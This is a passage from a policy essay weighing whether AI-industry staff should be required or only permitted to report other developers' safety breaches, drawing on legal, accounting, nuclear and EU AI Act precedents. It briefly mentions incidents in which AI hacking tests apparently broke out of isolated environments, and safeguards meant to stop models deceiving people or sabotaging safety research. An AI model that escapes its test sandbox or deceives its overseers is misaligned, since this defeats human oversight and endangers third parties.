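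BCS's code of conduct is much stricter than its AI policy. A member who becomes aware of "any breach" of the code by another member must notify BCS immediately, and BCS can expel members who break its rules. AI staff would take on this duty if they had to register with BCS on its present terms. But the duty would rarely help with a developer's breach, because the code governs individuals' conduct and expressly excludes the ethics of the organisations they work for. An engineer at A might have to report a BCS member at B who signed off the release, but would not have to report B itself.

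### How lawyers wrote a duty that can be enforced

American lawyers have had a duty of this kind since 1908, when the American Bar Association (ABA) told them in Canon 29 to expose corrupt or dishonest conduct in the profession (Fucile, *Tough Call*, 2022). Many states later required lawyers to report every violation of the professional rules. According to the ABA's comments, this made any failure to report an offence in itself, and the requirement "proved to be unenforceable".

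BCS's rule has the same flaw. Its code requires members to "respect and value alternative viewpoints", so on a literal reading a member must immediately report any other member who does not.

The ABA's current rule, Model Rule 8.3, is narrower. A lawyer must report another lawyer only if she knows he has broken the rules in a way that raises "a substantial question" about his honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) imposes a broader duty on solicitors in England and Wales, which differs most from the ABA's rule in how sure the reporter has to be.

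The ABA's rule requires a lawyer to report another lawyer's misconduct only if she knows it happened. California had no duty to report until August 2023, and its rule sets a lower threshold. Under the State Bar of California's *Rule 8.3 Reporting Professional Misconduct* (2023), a lawyer must report once she "knows of credible evidence" of a crime or of serious dishonesty. A draft of the Californian rule would have covered only crimes the lawyer had observed herself.

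Solicitors have to act sooner. Under paragraph 7.7 of the SRA's *Code of Conduct for Solicitors, RELs, RFLs and RSLs*, a solicitor must promptly report facts she reasonably believes are "capable of amounting to a serious breach" by anyone the regulator supervises. Under paragraph 7.8, she must also pass on facts she reasonably believes the SRA should have so that it can investigate whether there was a serious breach. The SRA had consulted on the wording after finding that law firms disagreed about when the duty began. Some thought they had nothing to report until they had established misconduct themselves.

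These differences would decide whether staff had to report in most AI cases. A's engineer knows that the shared records contain no results for several tests, but she doesn't know that B never ran them. She would probably have no duty to report under the ABA's wording, but she might under California's if the gap counts as credible evidence. A rule like paragraph 7.8 could require her to report as soon as she noticed the gap and found no innocent explanation.

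The same goes for an engineer at Hugging Face who recognised OpenAI's server name in the logs. She would not have known that OpenAI was responsible, but she would have had the kind of fact an investigator needs. A duty that required knowledge would not cover most of what staff can learn about other organisations, so an AI duty would have to use something like the English threshold.

A low threshold also brings in poor reports, and the SRA has tried to limit them. Its *Enforcement strategy* tells solicitors to report when in doubt, but adds that the SRA does not want complaints that are frivolous or about minor technical breaches. Its *Reporting and notification obligations* says solicitors should think about a concern before passing it on. If they decide against reporting after careful and rational analysis, regulatory action is "highly unlikely", even if the SRA thinks they were wrong. An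 AI duty with a low threshold would need the same defence, because another organisation's safety breaches are harder to judge from outside than a solicitor's accounts.

**Seriousness.** In the ABA's rule, "substantial" refers to how serious the offence is, not to the amount of evidence. The SRA considers factors such as intention, the harm done, and harm that people could reasonably have anticipated. Anticipated harm matters a great deal for AI, because most safety rules exist to prevent harm that has not happened yet. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would set too high a bar for a duty to report, as it does for a permission. A better test might be whether the breach hid a serious risk from the public or a regulator, or left the developer itself unable to detect one. B's skipped tests would count, but publishing a framework a week late would not.

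**Confidentiality.** Model Rule 8.3 does not require a lawyer to reveal information protected by her duty of confidentiality to clients. This exception has limits. The Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *When is a lawyer required to report the misconduct or potential misconduct* notes that, in one well-known case, a lawyer named Himmel argued unsuccessfully that his client had asked him not to report. But the exception is still wide, and an AI duty that copied it would require little reporting, because nearly everything A's engineer knows about B reached her under a confidentiality agreement.

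The English rule for solicitors is a more useful model. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) tells solicitors that confidentiality should not deter them from reporting, because disclosing information to a regulator so that it can do its job is likely to be justified. Legally privileged communications can be disclosed only if the client consents or the SRA demands them with a statutory notice. An AI duty could likewise override ordinary commercial confidentiality for reports to a regulator while protecting legal advice. An engineer could then ask a lawyer whether she had to report without obliging the lawyer to report too.

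A lawyer who fails to report another lawyer's misconduct can face professional discipline in California and in England. According to *Reporting Other Lawyers*, a guide from the insurer CNA, Washington and Georgia say only that a lawyer "should" report, and Georgia attaches no penalty. Georgia's rule is therefore not really a duty to report.

The stricter rules also protect the reporter. Paragraph 7.9 of the English code forbids solicitors to retaliate against anyone who reports on the basis of a reasonable belief, whether or not the SRA takes the matter up. In California, nobody can sue over a communication to the State Bar about a lawyer's misconduct, although a false and malicious report can be a crime. AI staff would need that immunity even more than lawyers do, given xAI's readiness to sue a former researcher.

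The UK Institution of Civil Engineers' *Code of Professional Conduct* (2022) requires a member to tell her employer or the relevant authority about a danger or wrongdoing that affects others, but only where the law protects people who report in good faith. A legislature could apply the same condition to people working in AI. A's engineer would then have to report only if a whistleblowing law covered her report, so an independent contractor without that protection would have no duty. The engineer could also fulfil the duty by telling A, which would make the rule easier to obey but also make it easier for A to suppress her report.

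Finally, the duty needs a rule for duplicate reports. A Californian lawyer must report even if she knows another lawyer has already reported the same conduct. In England, a solicitor can usually satisfy the duty by telling her firm's compliance officer, on the understanding that the officer will report, though she should be ready to report it herself if the officer disagrees. The English approach would suit AI better, because some breaches, like Grok 4's missing system card, are visible to every rival's staff.

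### Can a duty work without a licence?

AI staff, unlike lawyers, have no licence to lose if they ignore a duty to report. There are three possible replies.

One option is to create the licence, which has some public support. The Engineering Council reports a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults in which 82% thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. The survey did not ask about reporting.

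Licensing would also take a long time. Sharma acknowledges that a legislature would first have to require licences, and that a new body would then have to settle the qualifications, write the codes and define what it means to "build AI". That definition would probably leave out most suppliers' staff. Voluntary registration would be quicker but weak, because people expelled by BCS can still work in AI. A reporting duty alone does not justify creating a licensed profession, though there may be other good reasons to license AI engineers.

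A statutory penalty seems a better reply, because Parliament and Congress can fine people who have no licence. British law already penalises some people without licences for failing to report. Solicitors, insolvency practitioners and bank staff must all send suspicious activity reports about money laundering to the National Crime Agency, even though bank clerks need no professional licence. A statute could apply to anyone who learns of a serious breach while working for a developer, evaluator or major supplier, whatever their job title.

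A proportionate penalty for failing to report is hard to set. A criminal conviction would be harsh for an employee who misjudged a gap in another organisation's records. A modest civil fine, with a defence for anyone who considered the matter carefully, would be easier to justify. But it would deter less, especially when the employee expects that if she reports, she will lose a job that pays far more than the fine.

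The remaining option is for a developer to write a duty to report into its employment contracts and dismiss people who break it. This would need no legislation and could start immediately. But the employer would decide when to enforce the duty, and might discipline someone who hid a rival's breach but overlook someone who hid a partner's. Hugging Face would have been unlikely to enforce such a duty in July 2026, when its chief executive was publicly giving OpenAI the benefit of the doubt. A contractual duty might work for reports to the company's own compliance staff, but it can't stop companies from keeping quiet about each other, which was a large part of the reason for having a duty.

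### Competitors policing one another

Even a well-drafted duty raises an antitrust question, because it would require people who work for competitors to enforce rules against each other. A similar question arose over the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which once banned competitive bidding for engineering work. NSPE defended the ban as a safety measure, arguing that low bids lead to bad engineering, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978. NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* still carries a notice that the ban was removed because it unlawfully interfered with engineers' right to give clients price information.

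A duty to report illegal conduct to a public authority is very different from a ban on bidding, since no company has a legitimate interest in competing by breaking the law. The risk to competition is greater if the industry writes the standards. For example, a professional body run by staff of the largest developers might require six months of testing for every new model and oblige its members to report any company that did less. Smaller developers might be unable to afford the wait, and their rivals' employees would be enforcing the rule.

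In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma accepts that professions can use their rules to shut out competition. The earlier essay argues that licensing engineers is at least better than licensing companies, because licensed engineers can leave and start competing companies. That may be true, but it doesn't settle who writes the standards. Many of the people best qualified to write them work for the companies that would gain most from strict standards.

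Giving the job to a state licensing board would help only partly. According to NSPE's notice, the 1978 judgment did not affect state boards' own rules, including rules against competitive bidding. But in a 2015 case about North Carolina's dental board, the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who practise in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

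Reports can also contain commercial secrets. An account of B's skipped tests might reveal when B plans to release its next model and how well that model performs, which would be valuable information for A's managers. If the report went to an industry tribunal, employees of other developers might read it. The engineers' habit of calling the competitor first also carries a legal risk. If A's engineer persuades B to delay a release for more testing, an antitrust lawyer could see the conversation as two rivals agreeing on a release date.

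Most of this risk disappears if the duty covers only breaches of public law, such as SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, and staff report to officials rather than to a body of their peers. However, such a duty would not cover voluntary promises, like the one xAI made in Seoul.

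## The case for protecting those who report without obliging anyone

A duty limited to breaches of public law would also miss many of the dangers that worry AI staff most, because no law forbids them. Staff complained of this gap more than a year before California passed SB 53. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign sweeping agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

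That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns. In a passage that Bullock and Arnold quote, they also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were "not yet regulated". They wanted freedom to speak about their own employers, but did not ask lawmakers to punish anyone for staying silent.

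The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face suggests that they had a point. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, but the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a case based on public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

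An engineer at another developer who knew in July exactly how OpenAI ran its tests could not have known whether the tests were illegal. Even the state's lawyers took almost four months to sue, and they still have to persuade a court.

### Why a vague rule protects better than it punishes

A legislature could try to fix this by tying the duty to danger instead of illegality. The federal whistleblower bill would protect some reports about a "substantial and specific danger". Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

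Those words would have much harsher consequences in a law that required reporting. Suppose A's engineer thinks that B's new model may be dangerous but isn't sure the danger is specific enough. If the law only permits reporting, she can report the model, and a reasonable belief protects her if she is wrong. She can also wait until she knows more. If the law requires reporting, she could be fined for waiting, so her safest course is to report every model that might qualify.

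A duty to report could require staff to report most of the leading AI developers. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. Under such a duty, staff at every rival would arguably have had to report it.

Allowing the defence of careful consideration that English solicitors have would make such a duty fairer but very hard to enforce. An employee who kept quiet for convenience could say that she had thought about the danger and judged it too speculative, and there would be no rule to check her judgement against.

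Outsiders' partial knowledge makes this worse. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, then publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee there knows all of this, and one could at least argue for a penalty for hiding it. A rival's employee knows only the public statement and perhaps something a former colleague told her. If she had to report, the law would punish her for not acting on a rumour.

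The penalties would also fall on people with little power. A's engineer cannot order B to run its tests or make A confront B about them. Even if the duty came with legal protection from retaliation, such protection is never complete, so she would risk retaliation if she reported and a penalty if she didn't. If reporting were optional, she could stay silent when she doubted that the law would protect her.

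### How arguable a breach can be

Informed people can disagree even about whether a developer has broken a written and binding promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

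OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and experts had found that this model did not combine the two. But OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

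By September the Midas Project had alleged at least three violations by OpenAI that year, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report that draws on Fortune. In May OpenAI had published a new framework, under which it would give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no risk levels in the documents for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older framework, which has no separate assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. Anyone can check that the levels are missing, but whether the older assessment is good enough is a matter of interpretation.

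Under a duty to report breaches, every employee of a rival who read these documents would have had to decide whether OpenAI's interpretation of the framework was reasonable. A supporter of the duty could answer that employees need only report a suspicion and let the regulator interpret the framework. That is a good answer to the legal uncertainty, but the reports would have been of little value here. The Attorney General might have received hundreds of reports repeating an accusation already in the press. OpenAI's own staff could have added something new if they knew that the company's experts doubted the autonomy tests, but rivals' staff were unlikely to know that.

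### How the accountants gave up a duty

Accountants have already debated this question, and they moved from a proposed duty to report to a permission to do so. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that forms the basis for law or regulation in several countries. In August 2012 it proposed that accountants should sometimes have to break confidentiality and report suspected illegal acts by a client or employer. Its chair, Jörgen Holmquist, said in the announcement that confidentiality "must be overridden" when silence could harm individuals or society (IESBA, 2012).

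The duty in IESBA's *Responding to a Suspected Illegal Act* (2012) was a last resort. An accountant first had to try to confirm or dispel the suspicion, then raise it with management, and then go to more senior people if the response was poor. If that failed and disclosure was in the public interest, an auditor had to tell an appropriate authority. Other accountants had to tell the organisation's external auditor. They also had a right to go to the authority, and IESBA expected them to use that right.

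The board thought a requirement would produce more reports, make them more consistent, and might deter illegal acts. It also saw several arguments for giving accountants a right to report without a requirement. Accountants might not have all the facts, so a requirement could lead to more mistaken reports. People disagree about what is in the public interest. In some countries the courts may not be fair, and an ethics board cannot give anyone legal protection from retaliation.

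Respondents from most of the groups the board consulted doubted that the proposal would work. APESB, which sets ethical standards for Australian accountants, warned that if a client had foreign subsidiaries, a report with fairly minor consequences in Australia could expose someone in another country to the death penalty. In 2014 the board held meetings in Hong Kong, Brussels and Washington with more than 160 senior delegates from 27 jurisdictions.

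The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) dropped the duty to report in *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2015). Its legal advisers had told it that whistleblower protection usually comes with a specific legal obligation to report, and might not cover reports that only an ethics code required. The board also accepted the point about the death penalty. It feared that auditors would become "quasi-investigators" whom clients no longer trusted with information, and that accountants would avoid senior jobs in business or leave the profession.

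The board had trouble defining the trigger as well. Respondents found "public interest" too vague in 2012, and many delegates in 2014 thought "gravity of the matter" was no clearer. The board settled on "substantial harm", which it adapted from an American rule that permits, but does not require, lawyers to reveal certain misconduct by their clients. Some respondents complained that this term was also vague.

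Accounting firms and their representatives welcomed the change. KPMG thought that impractical requirements might lead clients to hire other professionals instead. Accountancy Europe, the European federation, argued that mandatory reporting could have weakened accountants' ability to influence clients about to break the law. Both had an interest in the outcome, since the duty would have fallen on accountants.

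Regulators were less happy. IFIAR's *Comments on the IESBA Exposure Draft* (2015), from an international forum of audit regulators, argued that auditors should have to report when management failed to act, unless national law prevented it. The OECD's anti-corruption division (2015) warned that a code that only permitted reporting would discourage countries from legislating a duty to report, because in its experience governments were reluctant to demand more of accountants than the international standards did.

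IESBA replied in *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2016) that it had heard no new arguments. All 18 board members present had voted for the final standard, which took effect in July 2017. Accountants may now report to an authority without breaching the code's duty of confidentiality, if the law allows it. They must still respond in other ways. Auditors must raise the matter with management, and even junior accountants in business must tell a superior or use their employer's whistleblowing channel.

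One of the board's reasons, given in 2015, was that a duty to report would make clients less open with their accountants. Its own answer to respondents undermines that argument. When they made the same complaint about permission to report, the board replied that any such harm would already have appeared in countries where accountants must report money laundering. Those countries impose a duty, so the reply applies to a duty too. The board's point about legal protection is sound for an ethics board but much weaker for a legislature, which can create a duty and the protection together.

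The standard is also an imperfect precedent for A's engineer because it excludes breaches by third parties. For example, an accountant may find illegal conduct while examining the books of a company her client wants to buy. The rules in the 2015 draft did not apply to her, although the board thought she might find its guidance helpful.

The objection about severe punishment abroad would matter a great deal for an international agreement to limit AI development. If a government secretly broke such an agreement, engineers on the project might be among the few people who knew. An engineer who told foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for espionage at home, so a duty to report would force her to break one law or the other. If she were allowed but not required to report, and were offered asylum, she could at least judge the risk for herself. Other governments could not rely on engineers to report,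 though, because a government that meant to cheat would choose staff it trusted to keep the secret.

### What the July 2026 guide would change

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, set out in detail what a good permission would contain. They wrote the guide for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They focus mostly on employees whose own company has ignored a risk and don't discuss reports about another company, but many of their recommendations would still help A's engineer.

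They want the law to protect people who report violations of state and federal law, or dangers to public health and safety, whatever the cause. If the missing tests left the public in serious danger, the law would protect the engineer for reporting them, even if B were too small for SB 53 to require it to follow its framework. The drafters would have to make sure the law covered any developer's conduct, which SB 53 probably does not.

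A reporter would need only a reasonable belief, which Ganz and Koch judge by what someone with similar expertise would believe in equivalent circumstances. This test suits an outsider, because a court would consider what she could see from A, not what B's staff knew. Ganz and Koch would also make her motive irrelevant, so B could not defeat her claim by showing that A stood to gain. And they would protect reports that people make as part of their jobs. Without that rule, A might argue that an engineer who reviews test records for a living was only doing her job and so was not protected.

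Ganz and Koch's recommendation on evaluators does the most for people who report a company they don't work for. It would protect organisations that assess critical risks, and those organisations' employees, from retaliation by AI companies. But the paper's examples of retaliation are workplace penalties such as dismissal, demotion and lost promotions. A developer is more likely to punish an evaluator by refusing to let it test the next model, and a law would need to forbid that explicitly.

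Their ban on gag clauses would apply to any company's contract that stops a covered person from making a protected disclosure. Unlike British law, it could therefore cover a confidentiality agreement between the engineer and B. They also recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures. That may help her even more, because B cannot dismiss her but can sue her.

Immunity carries a risk specific to reports about rivals. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. Ganz and Koch would protect reports to managers, which makes sense when the problem is at the reporter's own company. But when the problem is at another developer, the reporter's managers work for a competitor, and a report to them could give away that developer's secrets. It would be safer to limit immunity for such reports to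 disclosures made to officials and lawyers.

Ganz and Koch also want compensation to include lost equity. They cite self-reported data showing that engineers' median pay at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. Compensation for lost equity would help the engineer if A dismissed her. It could also help someone who had moved from B to A but still held equity in B, because the guide would protect former employees too.

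Many AI staff in the United States depend on an employer for their visa. Ganz and Koch would let a dismissed whistleblower stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct she reported took place. A sponsors its engineer's visa, so she would need this protection too, but she might find the test harder to meet because the evidence is at B.

Finally, they say that agencies receiving reports need technical AI expertise, and should acknowledge and answer each report by a fixed deadline. Expertise matters even more when the report comes from outside B, because the agency has to work out from a gap in the records which documents to demand from B. Answering the report could be awkward, however, because officials who told the engineer what they had found would be giving an employee of A confidential information about B.

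The guide's recommendations would not protect people like Barak and Marks, who criticised xAI in public. Ganz and Koch advise against having American law protect public disclosures, because they know of no American precedent for it.

### Would a permission leave most people silent?

Permission to report helps only if people use it, and California badly needs people to report because SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out.

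Supporters of allowing reports without requiring them reply that people stay silent because they are afraid or expect nothing to happen, and that a law can address both problems without punishing anyone. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, emphasises fear, since few workers can afford to lose their livelihoods. Ganz and Koch call the expectation of inaction "the primary deterrent". Neither piece offers data on why AI staff stay silent.

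Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. That finding covers only fraud that came to light, and it doesn't show how many witnesses kept quiet or whether legal protection persuaded the others to speak.

The evidence from accountants is somewhat better. External auditors told the OECD's anti-corruption staff that their duty of confidentiality was a barrier to reporting, so permitting them to report despite that duty should bring in some reports. Requiring them to report does not guarantee many more. In 2009, when EU law required accountants to report suspected money laundering, those in the UK filed more than 6,300 reports, according to IESBA. Accountants in France filed 77, those in Germany filed four, and those in Bulgaria, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovenia filed none. These figures cannot show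 how much a duty to report adds, because countries applied the law differently and have different numbers of accountants, but they do show that professionals can largely ignore such a duty.

Financial rewards can also encourage people to report. Bullock and Arnold say the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012 under a voluntary programme. Ganz and Koch do not propose rewards for AI staff. Rewards would make a report about a competitor look even more self-interested.

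Fear and a sense of futility probably aren't the only reasons people stay silent, especially when the breach is at another organisation. An employee whose own company skips its tests may feel partly responsible for what happens next, but A's engineer had no part in B's decision. She might be well protected and trust the Attorney General to act, and still decide that B's tests are not her problem. Merely permitting her to report wouldn't change that, which is the best argument for a duty.

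The OECD's staff also argued that letting accountants choose whether to report exposes them to pressure, because a threat might keep them quiet, whereas nobody gains by threatening someone who has to report. But if the authorities were unlikely to discover who knew, A could still pressure its engineer to stay silent under a duty to report. She would then face a threat from the law as well as one from her employer.

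The same officials suggested, as a compromise, requiring reports but excusing anyone with a justified fear of retaliation or liability. Most AI staff who know of another organisation's breach could probably claim that excuse today, so the duty would bind few people until their protection improved. A legislature could also pass the protections first and add a duty later if too few reports arrived. Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. This would help a legislature decide whether to add a duty, although no agency can count the people who knew of a breach and did not report it.

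## The case for placing the duty on organisations

Some advocates of better protection for whistleblowers also think the law relies on them too much. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch complain that the burden of reporting specific catastrophic risks falls on employees when it should fall on companies. Under SB 53, a developer must assess the catastrophic risk from its models, but it does not have to report the details of any particular risk or revise the assessment when it discovers a new one. An employee who knows the details must decide whether to risk her job by telling the state.

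This criticism is largely right. LawAI notes that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. But most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened, and a summary can leave out a specific danger. Ganz and Koch think the Office of Emergency Services could shift some of the burden back to companies by specifying in detail what their assessments must contain.

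The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July 2026, would go further. It would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

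SB 53 and the bill cover what a company knows about its own models. Neither would require one company to report that another had skipped tests. But the reasons for placing the duty on companies apply at least as well to what they learn about each other.

### What a company can do that its engineer cannot

A's engineer cannot tell from the shared records whether B ran the missing tests. But A as an organisation can search everything from the joint test, ask B for the results, and pay lawyers to work out whether B's framework is binding. Uncovering the July 2026 incidents took that kind of effort. Anthropic found its three break-ins only through a mass review of past test runs, which no single employee could have ordered. A can also pay a fine that would ruin an engineer, who could lose a visa or career as well.

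A duty on A would also help the engineer. SB 53 probably protects her only if she reports her own employer, but if the law required A to report B's breach, A would break the law by keeping quiet. She could then report A's silence with the act's protection, provided that legislators put the new duty in the same chapter as SB 53's other duties and that her job made her a covered employee. Her report would also reveal B's breach.

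The weakness is that a company knows only what its staff pass on. The engineer might tell a manager who values the partnership with B and tells nobody else. A could then say, perhaps truthfully, that its executives did not know. So a duty on organisations needs rules about how and how quickly information moves up the company, and who is responsible if nobody tells the regulator.

### Europe's duties to report someone else's system

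The EU's AI Act already requires some companies to report problems with other companies' AI, but not a developer in A's position. The duties apply to importers, distributors and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) of "high-risk" systems. These systems include software for hiring or credit scoring and AI that controls the safety of certain products. Two other provisions let outsiders raise concerns about general-purpose models, the kind that A and B build.

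| Who | When | Whom they tell | Duty or choice | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer (article 23) | It has sufficient reason to think a system breaks the Act, and the system presents a risk | The provider, its representative in the EU, and the authorities | Duty | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Distributor (article 24) | It has reason to think a system breaks the Act's requirements, and the system presents a risk | The provider or importer; also the authorities if the distributor has already supplied the system | Duty | December 2027 or August 2028 |
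| Deployer (article 26) | It has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk, or it identifies a serious incident | The provider or distributor, and the authorities; after a serious incident, the provider first | Duty | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Downstream provider (article 89) | It believes the provider of a general-purpose model has broken the Act | The AI Office | Choice | August 2026 |
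| Scientific panel (article 90) | It suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or is powerful enough for the Act's strictest rules | The AI Office | Choice | August 2026 |

A breach alone does not trigger any of the three duties. An importer that finds a system's paperwork missing must keep it off the market, but must inform the authorities only if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A deployer's duty does not depend on a breach. This is a sensible way to draft a duty for outsiders, because a hospital or a bank can often see that a system is behaving dangerously without knowing which rule its maker broke.

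Nobody yet knows how well these duties work, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed all three. They will start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The amendment did not postpone articles 89 and 90.

If A sold a product that ran on B's model, it would be a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system using a general-purpose model. It could then complain to the AI Office about the skipped tests, setting out the facts and the rules it believed B had broken. A joint test would not by itself give A that right. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, would have to hear about the tests from somebody. Neither a downstream provider nor the panel faces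 a penalty for staying silent. From 2027, the EU will therefore require a bank to report dangerous recruitment software, but will not require a developer to report a dangerous flaw it knows of in a rival's most powerful model.

### How the US nuclear industry reports its suppliers

American nuclear companies have had a duty of this kind since 1977. *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, Part 21 of the nuclear regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to companies that build, own or operate nuclear facilities or supply safety-related parts for them. They must report breaches of the nuclear safety rules that involve a "substantial safety hazard", and defects that could create one. A substantial safety hazard is a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of the public.

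Suppose the company building a nuclear plant discovers that a valve from a supplier does not match the specification in the purchase contract. Part 21 sets out what should happen next:

1. Someone at the company writes up the fault. The completed document counts as "discovery" and starts the clock.
2. The company has 60 days to work out whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report before the 60 days are over.
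3. If the fault could create such a hazard, a director or responsible officer must learn of it within five working days of the end of the evaluation. A responsible officer is a president, vice-president or other executive with authority over the work.
4. That person must notify the NRC by fax or telephone within two days, and in writing within 30. The written report identifies the supplier and, as far as the company knows, how many of the faulty parts exist and where they are.

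A supplier that finds the fault first must follow the same steps. If it cannot judge how dangerous the fault is, it has five working days to tell its customers, who must then do the evaluation. An officer who knows that the NRC already has written notice does not have to report the fault again. Construction companies and plant operators can also satisfy Part 21 by reporting under other NRC rules.

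A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC can personally face a civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime. Officers may ask someone else to notify the NRC, but they remain responsible for the notification. The civil penalty does not apply to the engineer who found the faulty valve. People not bound by Part 21 can still report a known or suspected defect to the NRC, which will withhold their names as far as the law allows.

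Part 21 places a duty on organisations, makes their executives personally liable to a penalty, and permits everybody else to report. A similar law for AI would address the worry about managers who withhold bad news, because A would need a procedure for getting the engineer's concern to an executive, who would have a personal reason to act on it.

Some details of Part 21 would also suit AI. It treats safety-related testing and consulting as part of the component they relate to, so an AI version could treat an evaluator such as Irregular as a supplier. Nuclear companies must state in their purchase contracts when Part 21 applies. If Anthropic's contract with Irregular had contained such a clause, both would at least have known to report a test environment with an unintended internet connection once they found it.

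Part 21 exempts suppliers of ordinary commercial goods and places the duty to report on whoever checks that such an item is fit for a safety-related use. Under that approach, JFrog, which sells Artifactory to all kinds of software companies, would probably have had no duty to report. OpenAI would have had one, because it relied on Artifactory to help keep its hacking tests isolated from the internet.

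But Part 21 would not help much with the case of A and B, because it is a good precedent for making companies report their suppliers but a weak one for making them report their rivals. Officers have to report only on facilities, activities and parts within their own organisation's responsibility. The company must report the faulty valve it bought, but it need not report a worse one that it hears about in a competitor's plant. By analogy, A would have to report a serious flaw in B's model if A had built a product on it, but probably not a gap in the records of a joint test.

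A nuclear company also has an easier judgement to make, because it can check a valve against the specification in the contract. An AI developer assessing another organisation doesn't have that organisation's full records, and often has no framework precise enough to measure them against. The nuclear rule's 60-day period also starts only when a document is completed, so a manager who wants more time can delay the paperwork. An AI law should start the period when an employee first raises the concern in writing.

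### Auditors and a self-regulator

An outside auditor has much better evidence than A, because B has to show it the records. Whether the government would hear about the skipped tests depends on which of several American schemes the auditor works under.

Six leading AI companies have each already promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator to check that their safety controls work as intended. They made this promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments at length. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure that problems are fixed. None of the commitments requires the auditor, the committee or the company to tell the government.

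The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The government has also not appointed a common auditor, and there is no set method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If B had signed the accord and its auditor discovered the skipped tests, the auditor could tell B's directors and no one else.

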